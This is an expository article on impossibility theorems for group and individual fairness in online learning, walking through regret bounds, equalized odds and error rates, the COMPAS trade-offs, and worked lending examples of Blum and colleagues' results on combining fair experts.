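# Impossibility results for group and individual fairness in online learning

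## Online learning, fairness definitions and what "impossible" means

Online learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with algorithms that make decisions one after another and improve from what they observe along the way. In the more familiar setting, batch learning, an algorithm trains on a fixed data set before it is used. Researchers have asked what happens when an online algorithm must also be fair, either to groups of people or to individuals. Much of the answer consists of impossibility results, which are theorems showing that no algorithm, or no algorithm of a certain kind, can meet some fairness requirement and also learn well. Several of these results concern requirements that are easy to meet with a fixed data set. Understanding them requires knowing the basic model of online learning, a few competing definitions of fairness, and what exactly "impossible" means.

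### A lender who learns on the job

Suppose a lender decides on loan applications as they arrive. In each of T rounds, one applicant arrives, with some features and a group, say, A or B. The lender approves or rejects the application, then learns whether the applicant repays (or would have repaid). It incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

The lender does not start from nothing. It has d prediction rules to draw on, which the literature calls experts, although an expert can be as crude as "approve everyone". Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, add groups to the standard protocol as follows. An applicant with a known group arrives. The learner (the lender's algorithm) commits to probabilities pₜ(f), the chance that it follows expert f in round t. An adversary, meaning whatever process chooses the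 data, picks the outcome. The learner then sees the loss ℓₜ(f) of every expert and incurs the average of these losses, weighted by its own probabilities. Call that average Lₜ. Regret is the gap between the learner's total and the total of the best single expert in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σₜ Lₜ − min over f of Σₜ ℓₜ(f)

A learner is no-regret if this quantity grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per round goes to zero. If regret is linear, meaning proportional to T, the learner's average loss stays above the best expert's by a constant amount. Regret only compares the learner with the best expert, so a no-regret learner can still perform badly if all the experts are bad. No algorithm could guarantee a low error rate in absolute terms, though, because every algorithm is wrong half the time on average when outcomes follow fair coin flips.

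Randomness is essential here, as a short proof in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows. Suppose the learner is deterministic and has two experts, one that always approves and one that always rejects. The adversary can work out each decision beforehand and choose the opposite outcome, so the learner makes a mistake in all T rounds. Exactly one expert is right in each round, so the better expert makes at most T/2 mistakes, and the regret is at least T/2.

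Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is the classic algorithm that escapes the trap. Every expert starts with weight 1. The learner follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight, and after each round it shrinks the weights according to the losses:

wₜ₊₁(f) = wₜ(f) · exp(−ε ℓₜ(f))

The number ε sets how fast the learner reacts. The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at d. In each round the total falls at least to a fraction exp(−εLₜ + ε²) of what it was, so a learner that loses a lot also destroys a lot of weight. After T rounds the total is therefore at most d · exp(−εL + ε²T), where L is the learner's whole loss. Yet the total cannot be smaller than the weight of the best expert alone, which is exp(−εL\*) if that expert's loss is L\*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

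L − L\* ≤ (ln d)/ε + εT

and the choice ε = √(ln d / T) turns the right-hand side into 2√(T ln d). With two experts and 10,000 applicants, the lender makes at most about 167 more mistakes, in expectation, than the better expert. With a million applicants the figure is about 1,665, which is less than two per thousand. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that no algorithm can improve on the order √(T log d).

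### Who chooses the data, and what the learner sees

That proof makes no assumption about how the applicants are generated. If they are independent draws from one distribution, the problem is much simpler, because the past is a representative sample of the future. Slivkins points out that the learner can then follow whichever expert has the lowest average loss so far, with regret of order √(T log(dT)). Because this rule is deterministic, an adversary can exploit it in the way described above.

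"Adversarial" means that the guarantee has to hold for every sequence, including sequences that drift, whether or not anyone is malicious. Blum and colleagues point out that lending data drift because repayment varies with the economy and because a loan can affect whether the borrower, or people around the borrower, can repay later loans.

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to what has happened so far. In the protocol of Blum and colleagues, both know the learner's algorithm, but only the adaptive adversary sees the history as it unfolds. An impossibility theorem is stronger if it holds for the weaker, oblivious adversary, because it shows that the learner fails even when the adversary can't react. Regret is also harder to interpret with an adaptive adversary. The formula compares the learner with an expert on the data that actually occurred,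 but if the lender had followed that expert from the start, different people might have applied or repaid.

Online learning problems also differ in how much feedback the learner gets. The lender above had full feedback: after each round it knew the loss from following each expert's advice. In a bandit problem the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, as when a website shows one advertisement and never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) compares the best achievable regret in the two cases. With d options and T rounds, regret is of order √(T ln d) with full feedback and √(dT) with bandit feedback. Adding options therefore raises regret far more in the bandit case, because the learner must try each option to find out about it.

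Real lenders see repayment only from people they approve, so they are in neither position. This is called one-sided feedback, or "apple tasting", after an inspector who can tell whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it, which spoils it for sale. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines it formally: the learner receives feedback only in rounds in which it predicts 1. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) places the problem in a general classification of learning under limited feedback. The best achievable regret is constant for "trivial" problems, of order √T for "easy" ones, T^(2/3) for "hard" ones and T for "hopeless" ones. Apple tasting is easy, so a learner with one-sided feedback can still be no-regret when there is no fairness requirement. If learning breaks down once a fairness requirement is added, the feedback cannot be the only cause.

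### Definitions of fairness

From here on, a positive outcome means that the applicant repays, and a positive prediction means that the lender approves the applicant. The false negative rate is the share of repayers the lender rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. A group's base rate is the share of its members who repay.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also object that if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even the perfect predictor, which approves exactly the people who will repay.

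Their own proposal, equalized odds, requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The decision may then depend on a person's group only through the true outcome, and perfect prediction is always allowed. They also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the same as equal false negative rates.

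Blum and colleagues propose equalized error rates as an alternative. This notion requires the average loss to be the same in every group, regardless of which kind of mistake causes it. Suppose the lender is wrong about 10% of each group, but every mistake in group A is a rejected repayer and every mistake in group B is an approved defaulter. The error rates are equal, but equalized odds is badly violated. Whether this is fair depends on whether the two mistakes do comparable harm. Blum and colleagues have medical treatment in mind, where any error may harm the patient equally. The notion is harder to defend in lending, where rejecting a repayer harms the applicant and approving a defaulter largely harms the bank.

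Calibration applies to forecasts, not to decisions. Of the people the lender gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% should repay, and as a fairness condition this should hold within each group separately. Otherwise a score of 70% would mean different things for A and B, and anyone using the scores would have a reason to consider a person's group.

All of these compare averages over groups, and an average can look fine while individuals fare badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals instead. They assume a similarity metric d(x, y), which gives the distance between two people x and y for the task at hand (this d has nothing to do with the number of experts). A decision rule M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

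D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the distance between the two distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the output can change no faster than the input. With only two outcomes, and the usual statistical distance for D, it comes down to approval probabilities. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and the lender approves one with probability 0.70, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.60 and 0.80.

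Treating everybody identically always satisfies the condition, so the question is how accurate a rule can be while satisfying it. Whether the condition is morally adequate depends mostly on the metric, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining one is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They also prove that the condition guarantees demographic parity between two groups only when the metric already places the groups close together as populations.

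### The clash on fixed data

The best-known impossibility results in fairness, which do not concern online learning, came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States by their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Defenders replied that a given score indicated the same risk of reoffending in both groups.

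Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were looking at quantities tied together by arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of positive predictions that turn out right. In a group of N people there are Np(1 − FNR) correct positive predictions and N(1 − p)FPR wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to correct is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions equal gives

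FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Repayers approved | 400 | 160 |
| All approved | 500 | 200 |
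| Defaulters approved | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

This example satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. It also violates demographic parity, because 50% of A and 20% of B get loans, and equalized error rates, because the lender is wrong about 200 people in A and 80 in B. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the factor p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Equal PPV and equal false negative rates would therefore have required a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate.

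Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, for the same average score among positive cases in both groups, and for the same average score among negative cases in both groups. Let y be the average score of the positives and x that of the negatives. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or

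x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Both groups have the same x and y. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the equation becomes x = 1 − y for one group and x = 0.25(1 − y) for the other. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even if small violations are allowed, the data must still lie close to one of these two cases.

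*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the argument back to disputes over educational and employment tests in the 1960s, and restates it as conflicts between pairs of requirements when groups have different base rates. A score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds carries no information about the outcome. If equal scores must mean the same chance of the outcome in every group, a score can satisfy equalized odds only if it predicts perfectly, and it cannot satisfy demographic parity.

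These clashes need at least two fairness notions and unequal base rates, but some online impossibility results require neither. Blum and colleagues give the learner experts that are each fair in isolation, which they define as performing equally well for every group on every possible sequence. With a fixed data set, the learner can stay fair by finding the best expert and following it. Online, the learner has to shift between experts as the data come in, and a changing mixture of fair experts may be unfair. For equalized odds, they prove that a learner that ignores group membership cannot in general be both fair and no-regret, even when the groups are equally large and have equal base rates.

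Even a single fairness notion can conflict with accuracy on fixed data. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves that if the best possible rule still has a loss of, for example, 10% on some group, then any rule with equal losses across groups has an overall loss of at least 10%. In that result, however, the fair rule falls short of a benchmark that may itself be unfair, whereas Blum and colleagues' experts are fair to begin with. Than also proves a theorem for noise-free problems, where a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists and the only obstacle is the finite sample. This theorem is less convincing as a result about disparity. It shows that the expected ratio of the two groups' losses (with a floor under the denominator) is at least 1/4 in the worst case, but a ratio of 1 means equal losses, so the bound is compatible with perfect equality.

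The main theorem of Smola and Smola holds even when base rates are equal. If the groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite checklist of criteria still leaves some other criterion violated. This limits what a checklist can certify, but it does not make any single criterion on the list unattainable.

### What "impossible" can mean

The strongest impossibility theorems, such as the equalized odds result, show that every learner meeting the fairness requirement has linear regret on some sequence. If that regret is 0.05 per applicant, the lender is still making five avoidable mistakes per hundred applicants after a million of them.

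Many results described as impossibility results show only that a fair learner learns more slowly. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that must choose between options with equal probability as long as the data are insufficient to determine which is better. In its linear setting, the lower bound on regret over T rounds is of order log T without this constraint, while regret with the constraint is unavoidably of order log² T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 14 and 191. The constrained learner still learns, since its average regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

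The same can happen with the Lipschitz condition. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives algorithms that satisfy it, up to a tolerance, with regret that grows more slowly than T. The regret splits into an ordinary learning term of order √T and a separate term due to fairness, which dominates once the feature space has four or more dimensions.

Other theorems rule out only some algorithms. For example, the trap for deterministic learners disappears if the learner randomizes. In fairness, Blum and colleagues showed that one run of multiplicative weights over all applicants cannot guarantee equalized error rates, but a separate run for each group can. Such a theorem therefore doesn't show that fairness is impossible in general.

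The timing of the constraint matters just as much. The equal-probability rule above binds in every round, so the lender may not favour anyone on a hunch, even at the start when it knows almost nothing. Blum and colleagues require fairness only over the long run, so a few early errors are acceptable if the group averages end up close. They also assume that the relevant part of each group grows in proportion to T, which rules out impossibility results that rely on very small groups. Error rates suit this long-run requirement because a false negative rate is measured over a group of applicants, whereas a Lipschitz condition can bind as soon as there are two people to compare.

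A fairness constraint may also apply only relative to past decisions. The lender might have to treat each new applicant at least as well as it treated similar earlier applicants, but be free to become more generous. This constraint doesn't protect the first applicant, and the lender is worst off if it is generous by mistake early on, because it must then be at least as generous to every similar applicant who follows.

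## How the order of arrivals produces unequal false negative rates

A lender can treat two groups identically in every round and still reject far more of the creditworthy applicants in one group than in the other. This happens when the lender changes its policy between rounds and the creditworthy applicants of the two groups arrive at different times. Blum and colleagues used this observation to prove two impossibility theorems, one for group-unaware learners, which ignore an applicant's group, and one for group-aware learners. Both theorems concern only the false negative rate, so they rule out equal opportunity and therefore the stricter equalized odds.

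### Fair experts and fair combinations

Only repayers matter for the false negative rate, so let S(g) be the set of rounds in which a member of group g arrives and turns out to repay. The false negative rate of an expert f on group g is its average loss over those rounds:

FNR_f(g) = (1/|S(g)|) · Σ ℓₜ(f), summed over t in S(g)

Expert f is fair in isolation if FNR_f(A) = FNR_f(B) on every possible sequence of groups and outcomes. The learner's own rate, FNR(g), is the same average with the learner's expected loss Lₜ in place of ℓₜ(f). A learner is α-fair in composition if, whenever all its experts are fair in isolation,

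|E[FNR(A)] − E[FNR(B)]| ≤ α

for every adversary that gives both groups a number of repayers proportional to T. The expectation averages over whatever is random in the sequence, so one unlucky run does not make a learner unfair. With α = 0.05, the two rates may differ by five percentage points.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows more generally that a system assembled from fair classifiers can be unfair, and that parts that look unfair can sometimes make a fair system. In the lender's case, the composition happens over time, as the lender moves from one expert to another.

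Read literally, fairness in isolation admits only experts whose expected loss is the same on every repayer. When a sequence contains exactly one repayer from each group, the expert must have the same expected loss on both, whichever two repayers they are and whenever they arrive. An expert that rejects everyone qualifies, with a loss of 1 on every repayer, and so does one that rejects each repayer with probability 30%. An ordinary credit-scoring model, which approves some repayers and rejects others depending on their features, would violate the condition on some sequence.

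With experts like these, the learner's false negative rate on a group depends only on the experts' fixed rates and on how often the learner follows each expert when that group's repayers arrive. If group A's repayers arrive mostly while the learner is following a harsh expert, and group B's mostly while it is following a lenient one, A has the higher false negative rate.

The order of arrivals does not produce unequal false negative rates when applicants are drawn independently from one distribution. As Blum and colleagues note, the lender can find the best expert within O(log d) rounds. Following that expert keeps the lender fair, apart from a short initial period whose weight in the average goes to zero. If two experts perform so similarly that the lender picks the worse one, it loses little, and that expert is also fair. Even a group-unaware lender that never settles on an expert would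 be fair in expectation, because the repayers of both groups are spread evenly over time and every change of policy affects them in the same proportions.

### A slump that may or may not end

For every α below 3/8, every group-unaware no-regret learner has false negative rates that differ between the groups by at least α on some sequence (Theorem 1). The sequence is balanced overall, with half the applicants in each group and half of each group repaying. An oblivious adversary can produce it.

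The proof uses two experts. The rejecter turns down every applicant. The noisy expert gives the wrong answer with probability β = 1/4 + δ, where δ is a small positive number, regardless of the applicant's group or outcome. Both are fair in isolation because the rejecter turns down 100% of repayers in each group and the noisy expert turns down a share β of them.

In each round, the applicant comes from group A or B with equal probability. Phase I, the first half of the rounds, resembles a slump that hits B harder. Each applicant from A repays with probability 1/2, but nobody from B repays. Phase II is either a recovery, in which everyone from B repays and applicants from A still repay with probability 1/2, or a collapse, in which nobody from either group repays.

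The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so before the first applicant arrives it can compute the expected fraction of phase I in which the learner will follow the noisy expert. If this fraction exceeds a small threshold, the adversary chooses a collapse; otherwise, it chooses a recovery.

Consider phase I. The rejecter errs only on A's repayers, who make up a quarter of all applicants, so its error rate is 1/4. The noisy expert's is 1/4 + δ. Each time the learner follows the noisy expert, it therefore loses δ more, on average, than the rejecter does. Let U be the expected number of such rounds. If a collapse follows, the rejecter makes no further mistakes, so the learner has no way to win back what it has lost, and its regret is at least

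δU

For a no-regret learner, U must therefore grow more slowly than T, so the learner has to reject almost everyone in phase I, including A's repayers. The collapse never happens to such a learner, but the possibility of it determines the learner's behaviour, because a no-regret guarantee has to cover a slump that never ends.

The recovery then arrives. The rejecter now errs on all of B and on half of A, which is 3/4 of the applicants, while the noisy expert still errs at rate β. Let N be the expected number of phase II rounds in which the learner goes on following the rejecter. The learner's total loss is at least

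T/8 + βT/2 + (1/2 − δ)N

The first term is the least it can lose in phase I, the second is what the noisy expert would lose in phase II, and the third is the price of lingering. The noisy expert loses βT over the whole sequence. Subtracting, the learner's regret is at least

(1/2 − δ)N − δT/2

so N can exceed δT/(1 − 2δ) only by an amount that grows more slowly than T. When δ is small, the learner must switch to the noisy expert almost at once.

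The learner ignores group membership, so it cannot treat A and B differently within either phase. It misses nearly all repayers in phase I and a share close to β in phase II. B's repayers all arrive in phase II, so B's false negative rate is close to β. A's repayers are split evenly between the two phases, so A's rate is close to (1 + β)/2. The gap is therefore close to (1 − β)/2, which approaches 3/8 as δ shrinks.

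Blum and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result, requiring only that the learner's loss be competitive with (1 + ε) times the expert's loss for a small fixed ε. They set δ = √ε so that the noisy expert's disadvantage exceeds the extra loss this allows. Their bounds give a gap of 3/8 − 34√ε, although the last line of the published proof has a plus sign instead of the minus. The error doesn't affect the result, because ε can be arbitrarily small.

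### The same argument with 8,000 applicants

Take T = 8,000, treat β as exactly 1/4, and let the lender follow the rejecter for the first 4,000 rounds and the noisy expert for the rest. In expectation, this is what happens:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in phase I | 1,000 | 0 |
| Of these, rejected | 1,000 | 0 |
| Repayers in phase II | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, rejected | 250 | 500 |
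| False negative rate | 1,250 of 2,000 = 62.5% | 500 of 2,000 = 25% |
| Defaulters approved | 250 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| All mistakes | 1,500 of 4,000 | 500 of 4,000 |

The gap in false negative rates is 37.5 percentage points. The false positive rates also differ, at 12.5% and 0%. The lender makes 2,000 mistakes over the whole period. The noisy expert would also have made 2,000, and the rejecter 4,000, so the lender has no regret.

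When β is exactly 1/4, the example does not show why the lender cannot follow the noisy expert from the start. If β is 0.26 instead, the noisy expert makes 2,080 mistakes in all and the lender 2,040, so the lender still has no regret. Had the lender followed the noisy expert throughout phase I, it would have made 1,040 mistakes there against the rejecter's 1,000, and after a collapse it could not have made up the difference. That difference is 0.5% of the 8,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the regret is linear. The lender could also stay with the rejecter for about 82 rounds of the recovery before its regret turned positive, but this would narrow the gap in false negative rates only from 37 percentage points to about 36.

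These figures also show that Theorem 1 gives little information about how many extra mistakes a lender risks by being fair. A lender willing to risk 40 extra mistakes can follow the noisy expert throughout phase I and avoid the gap on this sequence. With a worse noisy expert, at β = 0.35, the same choice risks 400 extra mistakes, and a no-regret lender still ends up with a gap of at least 24 points. Theorem 1 establishes that a fair group-unaware learner has linear regret and so fails the no-regret standard. But the constant in front of T can be small, and a bank might reasonably accept that regret.

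### When the lender can see the group

If the lender may use group membership, it can handle the sequence above by choosing experts separately for each group. In group A, the noisy expert errs on a quarter of applicants and the rejecter on half, in both phases, so the lender can follow the noisy expert throughout. In group B, it can follow the rejecter until repayments begin and then switch to the noisy expert. The lender then misses 25% of repayers in each group and makes about 1,500 mistakes, 500 fewer than before. Proving impossibility for group-aware learners therefore requires a different construction.

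Theorem 2 gives one, but under stronger assumptions. The adversary is now adaptive, so it sees the learner's probabilities before it picks each outcome. Group A is a minority that arrives with probability b < 0.49. The experts are the rejecter and an approver that accepts everyone, and each is trivially fair in isolation.

The constants in the proof are easier to follow with specific values, here b = 0.2 and T = 1,020,100, which keeps the fractions whole. Phase I lasts T/101 = 10,100 rounds, and about 2,020 of its applicants come from A. Nobody from B repays. For each applicant from A, the adversary checks the probability that the lender will reject them. If it is at least about 99% (the exact threshold is slightly lower), the adversary makes the applicant a repayer. Otherwise the applicant defaults.

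The lender might try to avoid this trap by keeping its probability of rejection lower. Suppose that probability reaches 99% for fewer than 20 members of A. Then it approves each of more than 2,000 other members of A with probability above 1%. All of them default, so the lender makes more than 20 mistakes in expectation. The rejecter errs only on A's repayers, and there are fewer than 20 of them. In this case the adversary arranges for nobody to repay in phase II, so the lender never catches up. The threshold is set slightly below 99% so that the shortfall is proportional to T and not just barely positive.

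A no-regret lender must therefore reject at least 20 members of A with near certainty. The adversary makes these members the only repayers in A, so A's false negative rate is about 99%.

In phase II, all 808,000 applicants from B repay and all 202,000 from A default. The approver makes at most 212,100 mistakes, counting every applicant in phase I and those from A in phase II. A no-regret lender makes at most that many mistakes, up to lower-order terms, so it can reject at most about 26% of B's repayers. The two groups' false negative rates therefore differ by at least 73 percentage points.

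Blum and colleagues state a smaller figure because they simplify at this step. They replace the minority's share b by its upper limit of 0.49, which allows the lender to reject B's applicants in about half of all phase II rounds. B's rate is then at most 0.5/(1 − b), and subtracting this from 0.99 gives the gap in the theorem:

(0.49 − 0.99b)/(1 − b)

Keeping b where it stands gives 0.99 − (b + 0.01)/(1 − b). The two bounds compare as follows.

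| Minority share b | Gap stated in Theorem 2 | Gap if b is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 points | 93 points |
| 20% | 36.5 points | 73 points |
| 40% | 16 points | 31 points |
| just under 49% | 1 point | 1 point |

Knowing each applicant's group does not help the lender, because by the time it sees that it has wrongly rejected A's repayers, no more of them arrive whom it could approve to lower A's false negative rate. It can then equalize the rates only by rejecting B's repayers until B's rate is as high as A's. This would satisfy the fairness definition, but B is the majority, so a lender that rejected nearly all of B would do far worse than the approver.

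This second route becomes available as the groups approach equal size. With b = 1/2, approving everyone in phase II is wrong about half the time, and so is rejecting everyone. A lender that rejected every applicant would have essentially no regret on this sequence and a false negative rate of 100% in both groups. Such a lender would be useless but would satisfy both requirements, so the construction does not prove impossibility when the groups are nearly equal in size.

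Another weakness of the construction is that A may contain very few repayers. In the example, the proof guarantees only 20 among some 204,000 members of A, about one in 10,000, and the share can never exceed about 1% because all of them must appear in phase I. The number grows in proportion to T, as the definition requires, but that requirement is meant to exclude results that rely on very small groups, and Theorem 2 is much closer to such a result than Theorem 1 is.

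### What each proof needs

| Assumption | Used in | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of outcomes changes midway | Both | The lender finds the best expert and follows it |
| The lender doesn't know which phase II is coming | Both | In Theorem 1, a lender sure of a recovery follows the noisy expert from the start, and is fair with no regret |
| The lender ignores group membership | Theorem 1 | The lender can choose an expert for each group, and this sequence produces no gap |
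| The adversary sees the lender's current probabilities | Theorem 2 | It cannot match each outcome to the lender's confidence, so the proof breaks down |
| Group A is less than 49% of applicants | Theorem 2 | Rejecting nearly everyone becomes fair and affordable |
| Repayers are rare in group A | Theorem 2 | The proof breaks down, because later repayers would give the lender a chance to improve A's rate |

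Although the proof breaks down, an oblivious adversary might still defeat group-aware learners in another way. Theorem 2 does not establish whether one can.

In both proofs, groups arrive at random throughout, and the adversary controls only the outcomes. In Theorem 1, the outcomes come from two fixed distributions, one for each half of the sequence. The later paper *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (Sun, Ramirez and colleagues, 2019) describes the impossibility as arising when an adaptive adversary can choose which individual arrives. This makes the result sound easier to escape than it is, because Theorem 1 requires only a single change in repayment behaviour at a time the lender cannot foresee.

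### Are perfectly fair experts too much to assume?

Blum and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), one referee thought the paper made a strong assumption, that every expert is non-discriminatory, but accepted it for the impossibility results. The referee found it less acceptable for the paper's positive result, which concerns equalized error rates, and doubted that this result was useful in practice. Another referee complained that the paper had no real-world example that fit its setting, and a third wanted experiments on real data.

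The paper's introduction answers the first complaint by noting that the assumption of perfectly fair experts makes the task trivial on fixed data and so strengthens any impossibility result. This is correct, because a learner that guaranteed fairness with any set of experts would have to guarantee it with perfectly fair ones, and the theorems show that it cannot. But they do not show that every real set of slightly unfair experts must lead to an unfair lender. Biases can offset one another, as Dwork and Ilvento found for other kinds of composition, so a particular bank's models might happen to produce fair lending.

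The same referee suggested a weaker adversary that draws outcomes from a distribution. If the distribution stays fixed, the problem disappears because following the best expert is enough. Theorem 1 already covers the case where the distribution may change once.

Real experts fall well short of the assumption. Sun and colleagues trained five standard classifiers on Adult, a data set of people's characteristics and incomes, and for four of them the two groups' false negative rates differed by about 20 percentage points. They study the easier setting, in which individuals are drawn independently, but even there, following the most accurate of such experts no longer makes the lender fair.

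One remedy is to run a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each combination of group and outcome. The learner doesn't know the outcome when it decides, so it picks at random between the two copies for the applicant's group, one trained on positives and one on negatives. It tunes the probabilities to bring the groups' error rates together. Once the outcome is known, it updates only the copy for that group and outcome.

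On Adult, this cut the gap in false negative rates to 0.08, from 0.17 with one copy per group, while average regret rose from 0.00 to 0.01. On two smaller data sets, the improvements were small relative to the variation between runs. The gain was larger in a simulation with four experts, each perfect on one combination of group and outcome and no better than chance on the other three. With 90% of people in one group and base rates of 70% and 30%, both gaps fell from about 49 points to just under 20. The theoretical bound on the gap includes the experts' own unfairness and does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. It also assumes independent draws, so it does not cover a slump that ends without warning.

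### The balanced case

Neither theorem covers the case where a lender sees group membership, the two groups are equal in size, and half of each group repays. Blum and colleagues say that their second result cannot extend to such balanced populations, but they give no learner that succeeds there. They leave open which group sizes and repayment rates make fairness in composition achievable.

Later work has mostly studied different questions. Sun and colleagues drop the adversary. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) lets an adversary choose the outcomes and gives a general criterion for when a learner can satisfy a group constraint. The constraints it works through, such as demographic parity and equal average payoffs, do not include equal false negative rates. The balanced case still appears to be open. An impossibility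 proof for it would need a sequence on which rejecting everybody is clearly worse than the best expert, and on which a lender that chooses separately for each group still cannot make up for the harm to the group it treated badly first.

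## Equal error rates as a way out, and where it stops

Blum and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that a learner can combine fair experts and stay fair if fairness means equalized error rates, which compare only the average loss in each group. The learner runs separate copies of multiplicative weights for groups A and B, each trained only on its own group's applicants. The result holds for any order of arrivals from the two groups and any losses between 0 and 1.

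Read literally, fairness in isolation would here require each expert to have the same expected loss on every applicant, not just on every repayer. Any no-regret learner would then be fair, because it could never beat the best expert on any applicant, and its total excess loss would be negligible in either group. The proof of Theorem 3 requires only that each expert's average loss be equal across groups on the sequence that actually occurs, so an expert may be right about some applicants and wrong about others.

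### Why the learner must not beat the best expert

Suppose the best expert for group A is wrong on 20% of its members. It then has the same error rate on group B and is the best expert there too. A no-regret guarantee keeps each copy's error rate from rising much above 20%, but it doesn't prevent the copy for B from reaching 5% while the copy for A stays at 20%. The proof therefore also needs a limit on how low a copy's error rate can go.

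Let L be a copy's total loss on its group, L\* the best expert's loss on that group, and η the learning rate. After each round, the copy multiplies an expert's weight by (1 − η)^ℓ, where ℓ is that expert's loss. The usual comparison between the total weight and the best expert's weight gives an upper bound on L. For the lower bound, Blum and colleagues show that at least a fraction 1 − η(1 + η)Lₜ of the total weight survives each round, where Lₜ is the copy's loss in that round. The total starts at d and ends at no more than d times the best expert's weight, so d cancels. Taking logarithms gives the left half of

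(1 − 4η)L\* ≤ L ≤ (1 + η)L\* + (ln d)/η

The best expert has the same average loss in both groups, so dividing by group size shows that the groups' average losses differ by at most 5η + (ln d)/(ηn), where n is the size of the smaller group. For ten experts and a tolerance of five percentage points, the theorem sets η to 0.05/6 and requires about 33,000 applicants from each group. If the experts' error rates differ between groups by up to κ, this bound increases by κ.

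Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, point out, crediting earlier work, that a copy with a fixed learning rate never beats the best expert at all. This follows because (1 − η)^ℓ is a convex function of ℓ, so each round multiplies the average weight by at least (1 − η)^Lₜ. The final average is therefore at least (1 − η)^L. It cannot exceed the best expert's weight, (1 − η)^L\*, so L ≥ L\*. With this sharper bound and a well-chosen η, the gap is at most √(ln d / n), and about 920 applicants per group are enough in the example.

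Choosing η well requires knowing how many members of each group will arrive, which a lender would not know. Guzmán and colleagues remove this requirement by letting each copy's learning rate fall over time. A copy can then beat the best expert by only about ½√(n ln d), and the gap is at most 1.5√(ln d / n). That raises the number of applicants needed from each group to about 2,100. Separate copies also learn a little more slowly, because each sees only part of the data. With two groups, the bound on regret rises by a factor of about 1.4. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (2024) also runs one copy of Hedge for each protected characteristic.

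### A single copy for both groups

Theorem 4 concerns a lender that runs one copy of the learning algorithm for all applicants. Suppose there are 8,000 applicants, two experts, and a learning rate of √(ln 2 / 8,000). In each of four equal phases, one expert is always right and the other is always wrong.

| Phase | Applicants | Expert that is right | Expert the lender mostly follows | Lender's expected mistakes |
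|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2,000 from A | First | First | 75 |
| II | 2,000 from B | Second | First | 1,926 |
| III | 2,000 from A | Second | Second | 75 |
| IV | 2,000 from B | First | Second | 1,926 |

In phase I, the second expert makes 2,000 more mistakes than the first. In phase II, the first expert is always wrong, but it still has the better record until the phase's last applicant, so the lender keeps following it. The experts are then tied, and the same thing happens with their roles reversed. Each expert misjudges half of each group. The lender misjudges about 4% of A and 96% of B, but it makes about 4,000 mistakes, as many as either expert, so it has essentially no regret.

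With one copy per group, the lender would be wrong about half of A and half of B. It would still make about 4,000 mistakes in total, so equalizing the error rates here means moving mistakes from B to A.

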